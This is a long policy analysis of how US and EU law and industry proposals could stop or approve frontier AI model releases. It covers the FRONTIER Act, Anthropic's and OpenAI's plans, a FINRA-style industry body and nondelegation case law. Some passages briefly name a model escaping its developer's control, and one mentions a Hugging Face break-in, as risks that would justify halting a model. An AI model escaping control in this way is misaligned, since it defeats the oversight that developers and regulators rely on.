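| December 31, 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the outside auditor and announce a plan for the technical controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | "Aim to" have the independent board committee meet to review compliance |

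These commitments come from a White House statement reported by CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). TNOnline's *EUA* (2026) adds that the companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. The dates make it possible to check whether each company has hired an auditor, but they don't specify what the auditor must examine, how much access it gets or whether the public will see its findings. The participants stressed that standards for auditing these controls still need to be developed.

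The officials at the meeting belonged to the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on October 4 to coordinate federal policy. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the group must report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, which would be about February 1, 2027. The group is also considering how existing liability laws could apply to AI companies. Ferguson is a vice chair, and his agency, the FTC, is investigating several of those companies. The FTC can punish unfair or deceptive conduct, but it usually does so after a product is on the market.

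### CAISI's place in the Commerce Department

CAISI's testers work under the same Commerce Secretary who signed the Fable 5 directive. The June order routes the department's advice through the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The Secretary can act against the testers' advice and withhold their findings from the public.

Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out the June order. It also describes a fight inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models. The pause affects how much weight CAISI's conclusions can carry. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that Fable 5's safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If that summary is accurate, it suggests that the June 12 directive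 went further than the technical evidence required, but the public has only the account of Anthropic, which benefits from that conclusion.

Agency funding is also uncertain. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relies on existing appropriations and leaves unclear what resources agencies will have for technical work such as benchmarking. The testing of GPT-5.6 showed that reviewing one model for a few weeks is manageable, but testing every new version from six or more companies would take many more people. Under a voluntary system, reviewers also cannot make a developer wait until the reviewers are ready.

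### Who can stop a release in December 2026

| Who | Power | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Can keep its own model off the market | Pressure to compete |
| Commerce Secretary | Can require an export license by letter, effective at once | Legally covers only exports, including access by foreign nationals |
| White House officials | Can ask a developer to wait or to limit its customers | The developer can refuse |
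| Director of the National Security Agency | Can designate a covered frontier model | A designation blocks nothing |
| CAISI | Can test a model and report on it | Needs the developer's cooperation |
| A developer's independent board committee | Can order management to fix problems, under the Accord | The company created it voluntarily |

The president can direct or reverse the federal officials in the table, and a court could overturn a letter on the few grounds the law allows. Of these federal powers, only the Commerce Secretary's binds the developer, and it gives White House requests more weight. The June letter is no longer in force, but its withdrawal does not prevent another one.

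Such a letter can block a release completely if the developer cannot verify its customers' nationality. Anthropic had to shut out Americans because it could not tell them apart from foreigners. A company that verified every customer's nationality could keep serving Americans under the same order, but it would lose its foreign customers and might have to keep some of its own engineers away from the model.

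The letter is also of little use against models that are already public or come from other countries. Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was one of the models that reproduced the Fable 5 demonstration in Anthropic's tests, and Lutnick could not have withdrawn it by writing to its developer.

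## Proposed laws for approving frontier models

Commerce Secretary Lutnick had to use an export law against Fable 5 because no US statute lets officials stop an AI model for being unsafe. Since June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and members of Congress have proposed laws that would create clearer powers to do so. Most of these proposals would let a developer release a model without pre-market approval. They differ mainly in who could then stop it, on what evidence and for how long.

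### Anthropic's framework and its later draft bill

On June 10, two days before the government forced its models off the market, Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework*. It would cover companies that use more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research and development budget above $1 billion. These companies would test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

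Each company would also regularly engage an independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the company's unredacted risk reports and its most capable models, and would publish its own review. Nobody would sign a release. A government agency could act only after finding one of four violations:

- The developer has not completed and published the required reports and evaluations.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
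- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's risk assessment or the evaluator found that its models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophe despite their safeguards.

The agency could then seek fines or bar the developer from releasing further models until it corrected the violation. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict a model already in use. Anthropic offers these blocking powers as options and suggests lawmakers could begin with something lighter.

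It also lists three possible safeguards against an overreaching agency. The agency might have to sue rather than impose penalties itself, with temporary measures available if a catastrophe is imminent. It might have to rely only on the four violations, not on its own assessment of the risk. It should also hold models with equivalent capabilities to the same standards, and a developer that objects should get fast court review.

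The second safeguard gives the most important judgment to an evaluator that the developer may have chosen. If a lenient evaluator found no serious risk, the agency could not act on its own scientists' contrary view unless it could show that the evaluator was unqualified or lacked time or access. Anthropic recognizes that companies may seek out lenient evaluators, and suggests that agencies rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones in high-stakes cases. That would make this safeguard much less risky.

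Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay alongside the framework. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary on an OpenAI plan of the same name, describes the two documents as proposing testing in the style of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with government power to block or reverse deployments that fail. Under Anthropic's framework, a developer could release its model unless the agency intervened. That makes the proposed power closer to the FAA's power to ground an aircraft already in service than to its type certification, which an airliner needs before it can carry passengers.

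Anthropic has since given members of Congress a private draft bill with a narrower blocking power. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) says that the Commerce Department would be the only federal agency that could act against a model, and that it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt it. The department would have to show a foreseeable risk that the model would soon kill or seriously injure over 50 people, or cause damage above $1 billion. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, so automated research alone would not be grounds for halting a model.

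Anthropic has an obvious interest in the court requirement because it lost its main product for 18 days under a letter that no judge had reviewed. The requirement would still protect any developer from an official with a grudge. Court review would take time, however, and judges would have to weigh evidence about viruses and computer networks that specialists dispute.

### OpenAI's evaluator cannot block a release

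OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would require a CAISI evaluation of the most capable models before public release, once the center has enough staff and expertise. CAISI would examine a model's capabilities and safeguards and recommend changes, but it could not approve or block the release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, then publish the findings and its response to them. Large developers would also hire an outside auditor each year.

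OpenAI's plan would have models tested before release but let developers ignore the results, so it is not pre-market approval. If CAISI missed a legal deadline because it lacked staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty. American drug law worked somewhat like this before 1962, but it let the government refuse a drug within the time limit, whereas OpenAI's plan includes no power to refuse a model.

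OpenAI argues that good evaluation needs several sources of expertise rather than a single gatekeeper. Its plan would also make developers responsible for publishing, which would prevent a repeat of the pause in CAISI's public reports. Disclosure can work when customers care about the finding. For example, a bank might refuse to buy a model that CAISI had criticized for leaking data.

It works less well against a catastrophe, because the people harmed may not be customers. Khan points out that disclosure does not stop a developer from releasing a model that CAISI warned against, and that damages paid after a biological attack do not undo it. She also criticizes the deadline rule because it constrains developers least when CAISI is busiest, and suggests a time-limited extension instead. An extension would be better than automatic permission if the law allowed only one, since repeated extensions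 could amount to an indefinite refusal.

### The FRONTIER Act

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released *The Great American AI Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026), a discussion draft of a broad AI law. The draft relied on licensed outside organizations to assess developers' safeguards. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would also have suspended state laws on AI model development for three years.

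On July 23 they introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill based on that work. It would put developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations into three tiers. All would have to publish a report on each new model and notify the government of critical safety incidents. Large developers would also have to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit of whether they follow it. Very large developers would have to retain a licensed evaluator with continuing access to their records, staff and systems. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would license the evaluators.

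The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets an unusual standard for evaluators, under which safeguards are acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the size and probability of both. The FDA also weighs benefits against risks, but it can compare a migraine pill's effects on pain and on the liver in the same group of patients. An AI evaluator would have to compare faster programming and better medical research with a small, poorly known chance of mass death.

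Under the bill, evaluators would have reasons to be strict and reasons to be lenient. An evaluator would generally lose its license if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. Excessive caution is not among the listed grounds for losing a license. But an evaluator may want to keep its client, and the bill would protect it from nearly all lawsuits if a model it had assessed caused a catastrophe. It is hard to predict which influence would be stronger.

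An evaluator that finds an "imminent catastrophic risk" must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary may then suspend or restrict the model, including its development and internal use. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office describes two kinds of order. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and expires after 45 days. A final order needs a written finding, expires after 90 days, and needs a new finding for each renewal. The developer can demand a fast hearing at which the Secretary must justify the order, then challenge it in the federal district court in Washington and the appeals court above it. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day.

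This is an emergency power to stop a model, not pre-market approval, but the bill would let the government intervene earlier than a review at release would, because the Secretary could halt training or internal testing. The blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that officials would learn about more than they could act on, since most of the incidents that developers must report involve no actual harm. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would probably count as a reportable loss of control, but to stop the model, the Secretary would have to find a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

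The bill would also make emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This should rule out an export letter issued for that reason. An administration could still try to justify a letter on other grounds, such as the danger of a foreign government getting access to the model.

### Other bills and their prospects

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to take part in a testing program run by the Department of Energy. A company that released a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. To release a model, a developer would have to cooperate with the program but would not need a good test result, so the bill does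 not require government approval. The Energy Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which could lead to licensing.

Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act is much closer to a licensing regime. It would require federal pre-market approval for high-risk systems and would also license the companies themselves. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that a company worth $1 billion or more would need Congress to approve its right to operate, while a smaller one would need a charter from a new federal authority. Charters would need renewal every 10 years. The proposal is an outline that has not been introduced as a bill, and it does not define "AI company".

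Several other plans would stop models without approving them individually.

- The AI Kill Switch Act, by Representative Ted Lieu, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) requires the Secretary to consult the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence first.
- The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would forbid the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until Congress had created a safety agency.
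- A draft by Senate negotiators would impose a duty of care on AI companies, give Washington power to block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, citing Reuters.

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the FRONTIER Act as in a House committee in September. By mid-November the bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

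Democrats will then control both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) puts their majorities at 259 seats to 173 or more in the House and at least 56 to 44 in the Senate. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that President Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry. If every member voted, overriding his veto would take about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. A bill with Republican sponsors, such as the FRONTIER Act, therefore seems more likely to pass than a ban or a charter system.

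### Laws in Europe, California and Illinois

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents, but does not need the Commission's permission to release the model. By contrast, most innovative medicines need EU approval before they can be sold.

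The Commission's AI Office can demand documents and test a model itself or through outside experts. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to enforce these rules. It can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model already on the market, although a recall would have little effect on an open-weight model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer can challenge the Commission's decision in the EU courts.

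California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they use outside evaluators. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about critical incidents. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring outside audits. An auditor can report that a company broke its own safety rules but cannot keep the company's model off the market, so neither law requires pre-market approval.

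Congress may override these state laws. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing their own requirements for catastrophic-risk reports, audits and incident reporting. OpenAI also wants a single federal standard and argues in *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that no state can fully match the federal government's expertise and resources for testing. Anthropic's framework opposes overriding state law unless the federal rules are at least as strict as the framework's strongest proposals. Khan warns of a gap if Congress overrides the state laws before CAISI has working tests and standards. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping the state laws in force until the federal system starts operating.

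### A disputed biological risk with a rival two weeks away

Suppose a developer has $20 billion in annual revenue, spends even more on AI, and plans to release a model on March 20. Its own tests find no serious danger. On March 10 an outside evaluator reports that the model, with its filters on, gives amateurs substantial help in making a dangerous virus. Half of the responsible agency's staff find the experiment convincing, while the other half think the amateurs could have found the same steps in a textbook. A rival will release a similar model on March 24.

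| Design | Who could stop the model | Can it go on sale while staff disagree? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework | The agency, perhaps only through a court | Yes |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge, if Commerce asks | Yes, unless the judge halts it |
| OpenAI's plan | Nobody except the developer | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Secretary | Yes, unless the Secretary issues an order |
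| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | The Energy Department, if the developer does not cooperate | Yes, if the developer cooperates |
| Jayapal's charter plan | The federal approver, by withholding approval | No |
| EU AI Act | The Commission, once the model is on the market | Yes |
| California and Illinois laws | Nobody except the developer | Yes |

The FRONTIER Act would require the quickest decision in Washington if the evaluator considered the risk imminent. The evaluator would have to refer the case by March 13, and the Secretary could suspend the model that day if there was no time to let the developer fix it. Staff would not vote, but the developer could use the skeptics' memos at its hearing, much as the plaintiffs in the Plan B case used the FDA's own scientific record.

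The textbook argument would matter legally, because the bill's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. The developer therefore probably could not defend itself by saying the rival's model would soon give the same help, although Anthropic made a similar argument about Fable 5.

If the evaluator considered the danger serious but not imminent, it would have seven days to send a supplemental report, and the developer would have another seven to reply. The process could last until March 24, with both models on sale, because neither step stops a release.

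Under Anthropic's framework, the evaluator's report could establish the fourth violation even if half the agency disagreed with it. But that violation concerns models "as deployed". Read literally, that wording could leave the agency without grounds to act until March 20, unless internal use counted as deployment. Lawmakers could fix this by adding "or as the developer plans to deploy them".

Anthropic's safeguards could conflict if the rival's evaluator ran a weaker experiment and found nothing. Equal treatment would require the agency to hold both models to the same standard, but the limit on its discretion would prevent it from using its own assessment against the rival. The agency could end up restricting only the more carefully evaluated model. A law could avoid this by letting the agency order a second evaluation of any similar model.

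OpenAI's plan would leave the launch decision to a developer that expects to lose customers in two weeks. CAISI's divided staff might recommend more testing, recommend nothing, or miss the deadline. In all three cases, the developer could launch on March 20 as long as it published any findings and its response.

Only Jayapal's plan would remove the race, since the rival would need approval too. If the skeptics were right, though, two harmless models would wait for an agency that could not decide. The FRONTIER Act's temporary orders are a reasonable compromise between these errors, but only if the Secretary applies them consistently. A provisional order issued on March 13 would last until April 27. If the Secretary took no action on the rival, the rival would have the market to itself for 34 days.

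### Do thresholds protect incumbents?

A coverage threshold decides which developers a law applies to. These proposals measure size by computing power, money or both.

| Law or proposal | Training operations | Revenue and spending |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework | More than 10²⁵ | Over $500 million in yearly AI revenue, or over $1 billion in yearly AI research spending |
| FRONTIER Act, all frontier developers | More than 10²⁶ | No minimum |
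| FRONTIER Act, large developers | More than 10²⁶ | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, over three years |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | More than 10²⁶ | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, over three years |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | More than 10²⁶ | No minimum |
| California SB 53, large developers | More than 10²⁶ | Over $500 million in yearly revenue |
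| EU AI Act, presumption of systemic risk | More than 10²⁵ | No minimum |

Critics say big AI companies support such laws because they can afford to comply and challengers can't. Khan calls the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's plan a "tollbooth" that a startup faces just as it reaches the frontier. Supporters reply that small companies are exempt.

Both are partly right. Suppose compliance costs $20 million a year. A company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 percent of it, and one that had just passed $500 million would spend 4 percent. A company with $499 million might pay nothing. The burden falls most heavily on midsize companies just above the threshold, and could give companies near it a reason to stay below. Still, for a developer that qualifies under Anthropic's proposal by spending $1 billion a year on research, compliance would equal only 2 percent of that budget. A long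 delay would probably hurt it more than the compliance cost.

The FRONTIER Act's tiers would favor smaller rivals in one respect, because only very large developers need a licensed evaluator. If the rival in the example had earned $4 billion over three years, no licensed evaluator would monitor its model or have a duty to warn the Secretary. A developer also leaves the lowest tier only if it meets both the revenue and the spending test, so a research company that had spent $20 billion but sold nothing would stay there. Anthropic's framework would cover that company because meeting either test is enough.

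Jayapal's plan has no exemption for small companies, so even a tiny AI company would need a charter before it could operate, unless the eventual definition excluded it. That would be a much higher barrier to entry than any of the thresholds in the table.

The better objection to financial thresholds is that a small company's model can be as dangerous as a large one's. The computing power used to train a model is more closely related to what it can do, but the relationship changes as training methods improve. If improvements halved the computing power needed for a given capability each year, a model that takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train today would take only 7.5 × 10²⁵ in two years, and the FRONTIER Act would no longer cover an equally capable model trained then.

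Anthropic acknowledges this problem and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make more sense. The FRONTIER Act handles it badly, because the Under Secretary could raise the thresholds by regulation but would need Congress to lower them. This protects small companies from a regulator that keeps expanding its reach, but it also means that officials who discovered a dangerous model just below the thresholds could not bring its developer under the law.

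Incumbents may gain more from helping to write the tests than from the thresholds. OpenAI wants CAISI to work with developers on ways to measure how much AI is speeding up AI research. Khan argues that even a neutral law becomes an industry regime if companies shape its measurements. CAISI needs the developers' expertise, but it could publish its methods, have outsiders check them and keep the final decision. Khan also suggests that with roughly five frontier developers, government staff could do the evaluations directly, which might be faster than building an industry of private evaluators.

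## Industry-run approval and a veto for AI firms

Several AI companies want to fund and help run the body that tests their models. They usually cite the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as a precedent. Brokers fund FINRA and help govern it under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. A similar body for AI could give companies a say over their rivals' models as well as their own.

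### How FINRA works

A brokerage firm must join FINRA before it can trade securities for the public, and more than 3,000 firms belong. Industry fees pay for its $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as the SEC's, according to *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026). Its board has 12 public governors, who may not have a material business relationship with a member firm, and 10 industry governors, who must have a current or recent tie to one. Member firms elect most of the industry governors, voting in groups by firm size.

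FINRA writes rules on subjects such as fraud, record-keeping and the supervision of employees. A minor change takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse it. A major change needs public comment and SEC approval first, which often takes a few months. The SEC can also add to or delete from FINRA's rules on its own initiative, so FINRA's members don't have final authority over them.

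FINRA's staff inspect firms and investigate suspected violations. If a firm disputes a charge, a hearing panel that usually includes two members from the industry decides the case. Penalties range from fines to a permanent ban. The firm can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

FINRA's powers mostly concern firms and people. It decides who may work as a broker, but it generally does not approve the stocks and bonds that brokers sell. A body that had to approve each AI model would need a power over products that FINRA mostly lacks.

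### From Google's paper to a body without a supervisor

Thomas, then a Harvard law student, proposed an AI version in April 2026. In June, Google published a policy paper proposing a similar body, which it called a FARO. According to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026), Google's proposed rules would also cover foreign models. In the long run, each country would test its own companies' models and recognize other countries' approvals.

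Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, published the best-known version in July. According to *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026), the leading AI companies would fund the body, and its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of the open-source community. It would decide which models count as frontier models and test them, working with government laboratories on national security. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, at least 30 days before release. Once the tests proved effective, the system could become mandatory for any model distributed in the United States, which would make it a form of pre-market approval.

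Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the idea, and Sam Altman of OpenAI called it "thoughtful". Even David Sacks, who has generally opposed licensing, preferred it to direct government regulation. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio understood the practical case for a voluntary start but wanted a precise plan for making the system mandatory.

Within days, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan. The report, reprinted in Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), described an independent regulator that would vet models with industry input under SEC oversight. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the proposal.

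The effort then stalled. A draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). A Chinese account of the same events, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), attributes this to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. It adds that the White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

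OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, as reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. The body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would support outside testing of models before release, set standards for reporting safety incidents and certify auditors. The companies had not decided whether it would test models itself. There was no public sign of a launch by early December.

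The planned authority would lack most of what makes FINRA effective. No law would require developers to join, no agency could change the rules, and a company that disliked a decision could leave.

### Mark Thomas's design

Thomas's July article gives a much fuller plan, which Congress would have to enact. Any organization with a model trained using at least 10²⁶ operations would have to join, except for foreign companies and for organizations that only deploy open-weight models. The supervisor would be a new agency in the Commerce Department, built around CAISI's testing staff. The agency would control the membership threshold because existing members could otherwise set it to their own advantage.

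Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. In his April version, every member company had its own seat. In the July version, members elect the industry governors, which makes it harder for one company to push rules that mainly help itself. Founding companies might still each have a seat at first.

A nominating committee with an independent majority would propose candidates for independent governor. A candidate would need support from a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the sitting independent governors. The supervisor could veto the winner. Governors would serve for more than four years, and only the board could remove them.

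Technical staff would draft the rules, with help from employees on loan from the developers. The board would vote on each rule, and the supervisor would approve it or send it back. The supervisor could also ask for a rule on a particular subject by a deadline and write its own if the response was inadequate.

A model would have to pass safety tests before deployment, even if only the developer's own staff would use it. Separate enforcement staff would run the tests and audits. If a developer disputed a finding, the two sides would first try to agree on a fix. If that failed, the case could go to the board, then the supervisor, then a federal court.

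### Where companies could block

On a board with 10 independent governors and eight from industry, a candidate for an independent seat would need five industry votes, so four industry governors acting together could block anyone. Thomas wants independents whom the industry respects, but this rule could also exclude a well-qualified critic. He does not say whether governors would stay on until replaced. If they had to leave, a long deadlock could eventually give the industry governors a majority.

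A rule needs 10 of the 18 votes. The eight industry governors cannot block a rule that all 10 independents support, but if one independent joins them, the vote ties nine to nine and the rule fails. If there were only seven industry governors, they would need two independents to block it.

| Decision | Industry governors together | One company alone | Who could get around a block |
|---|---|---|---|
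| Filling an independent seat | Can block | Only if its governor has the deciding vote | Nobody, under the July design |
| Adopting a rule | Can block with an independent's help | Cannot block | The supervisor, by writing the rule |
| Clearing a member's model after a dispute | Can decide the case if the independents split | The developer can withhold its own model | The supervisor or a court, but neither could make the developer release it |
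| Clearing a foreign company's hosted model | Can help set the rules it must meet | Cannot block | The supervisor, by changing the rules |
| Clearing an open-weight model | No vote | Cannot block | The supervisor makes the decision |

An individual employee might also be able to hold up a release. Thomas suggests that the safety officers who sign off on a developer's evaluations could need a license from the industry body. An officer who refused to sign could delay their employer's model unless another officer signed, much as a Qualified Person can stop a batch of drugs.

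### The disputed biological risk under this design

In the earlier hypothetical case, a model is planned for release on March 20, and a rival's is due on March 24. Shortly before the March 20 release, an evaluator warns about a virus, and the responsible staff are evenly split over the warning.

The outcome would depend on what rule the industry body had already adopted. In an example from Thomas's April article, a model that scores above a set threshold on a biological test must be tested further. If the results are inadequate, the developer must add safeguards or hold the model back. Under such a rule, the developer could not go ahead on March 20 unless its model had passed. The rival would face the same tests, so it could not win customers by skipping them.

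The staff would still have to agree on what counts as passing. If they failed the model, the developer might offer a stronger filter. If the two sides couldn't settle, the case could eventually reach the board. If the independent governors split five to five, as the staff did, any five industry governors voting together could decide the case. An independent majority restrains the industry only when most independents agree, and they are least likely to agree when the evidence is this uncertain.

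One of those industry governors might work for the rival. She could vote to keep the model off the market and protect her company's launch, or vote to clear it because her company's model faces the same test four days later. Thomas's article includes no rule requiring her to step aside, and Congress would need to add one. The article also sets no deadline for resolving a dispute, so the model could wait for months even if the skeptics were right.

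Under Hassabis's voluntary stage, the developer would submit its model by February 18 and the rival by February 22. Both could then release their models on schedule, regardless of the test results. The three companies' planned authority might have no more power to stop them, since it would have no legal backing.

### What industry control could add

Developers' employees know the most about how frontier models work, and a government agency would struggle to hire them. Thomas estimates that a very good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year. An industry body could pay that much, and developers could lend it staff with current knowledge. The body could also change a test quickly as models improve, if it had something like FINRA's fast track for minor rules.

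Politics has made federal expertise less dependable. Kahn reports that Chris Fall resigned in July after about three months as CAISI's director. The administration had replaced its original choice for the job because he had once worked for Anthropic.

Thomas also argues that an industry body would be harder for a president to control. He writes that after the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can remove the leaders of independent agencies at will, so formal independence no longer protects a regulator. The president would not be able to remove the governors of a private body.

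The pay argument supports better funding more than it supports giving companies votes. Drug companies' fees already help pay for FDA reviews, but no drug company sits on a board that approves medicines. Thomas accepts that Congress could in theory give an ordinary regulator high salaries, industry funding and faster procedures. But he says it has never done so, while it has repeatedly created supervised industry bodies. That is a reasonable political judgment, though a large AI disaster could change what Congress is willing to pay for.

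Industry-run approval would also be only partly insulated from politics. A president who controlled the supervisor could still have it veto candidates and reject rules. Unless Congress also changed export law, the Commerce Secretary could send another letter like the one that took Fable 5 off the market.

Thomas's best argument is that mandatory rules would stop careful companies from losing business to careless ones, but rules written by a government agency would do the same.

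### Capture and exclusion

FINRA's record gives critics some support. Brad Bennett, its former enforcement chief, has said that its fines are too low and that some large firms find it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to comply. FINRA can put a "restricted" label on high-risk brokerages, but the consulting firm SLCG found that FINRA had labeled none in the first year, although at least 13 seemed to qualify. SLCG advises securities litigation firms, so it has an interest in the subject, but it worked from public records.

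In an earlier scandal, researchers found in 1994 that dealers on the Nasdaq market almost never quoted some stocks in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide. FINRA's predecessor, the industry's own regulator, had not stopped this. According to Thomas, the SEC responded by requiring more varied boards, with seats reserved for the public. He adds that the SEC has compared this model with alternatives and consistently concluded that its benefits outweigh the risks of capture.

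An industry body for AI would have perhaps a dozen members, so a supervisor could watch each one closely. But each member would be richer and more influential than a typical broker, and the body would depend heavily on the cooperation of a few. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, Steele (2026) concludes from financial history that industry bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. The Council on Foreign Relations article *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* is more open to the idea, arguing that the design choices will determine whether such a regulator works.

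Exclusion may be a bigger problem than lenient enforcement. The planned standards authority did not expect to evaluate Meta or many open-model developers in its first round, though its standards might cover them later. These developers could then have to meet tests that their competitors designed. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a small group of companies should not set the rules for everyone, according to Le360's *OpenAI, Anthropic et Google travaillent à un régulateur de l’IA* (2026).

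Thomas would keep foreign companies from voting. He argues that their employees could not get the security clearances needed for sensitive tests, and that Congress would never let a Chinese company help write US rules. His argument seems fair for classified work, but it would not justify a standard that foreign models failed for reasons unrelated to safety.

He would have the supervisor keep a registry of open-weight models that had passed publicly funded tests. A company that used one would have to attest that it had not weakened the safeguards. This takes the decision away from competitors, but a business that adapts an open model might not know whether its changes had weakened them. Sacks raised a similar concern about Dario Amodei's proposals for AI legislation, arguing that large companies could absorb the fixed costs but that the rules would not work for the many small custom models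 businesses use (Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026)).

### How much government power a private body may hold

A law that gives companies power over their competitors can violate the Constitution. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court considered a law that let the largest coal producers, with the agreement of miners' representatives, set working hours for the whole industry. The Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because the producers' interests could conflict with those of the competitors who would have to follow their rules. The case gave rise to the private nondelegation doctrine, which limits the government power that Congress can give to private parties.

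Congress then passed a law under which coal producers only proposed minimum prices, and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld the law in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940) because the commission had the final say. Courts have long accepted FINRA for much the same reason.

Recent cases have focused on how much control the government must keep. In 2022 a federal appeals court struck down a private horse-racing authority's rulemaking power because the FTC could reject the authority's rules but not rewrite them. Congress then gave the FTC the power to rewrite them. In 2024 the same court accepted the revised rulemaking system but ruled against the authority's enforcement powers, while two other appeals courts upheld the whole arrangement. In 2025 the Supreme Court told lower courts to reconsider the question.

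FINRA tried to expel Alpine Securities through a fast-track process. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the federal appeals court in Washington held that FINRA could not expel the firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, because Alpine would probably go out of business in the meantime. The court let the rest of FINRA's case continue. In 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal.

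Thomas's design would meet many of these objections because the supervisor approves every rule and can write its own rules. The riskiest part is that a refusal takes effect before the supervisor has seen the case. Keeping one model off the market for a month is less drastic than expelling a broker, but it could ruin a startup with only one product. Congress could reduce the risk by letting the industry body make a recommendation and requiring the supervisor to decide within a fixed time. European drug approval works roughly this way.

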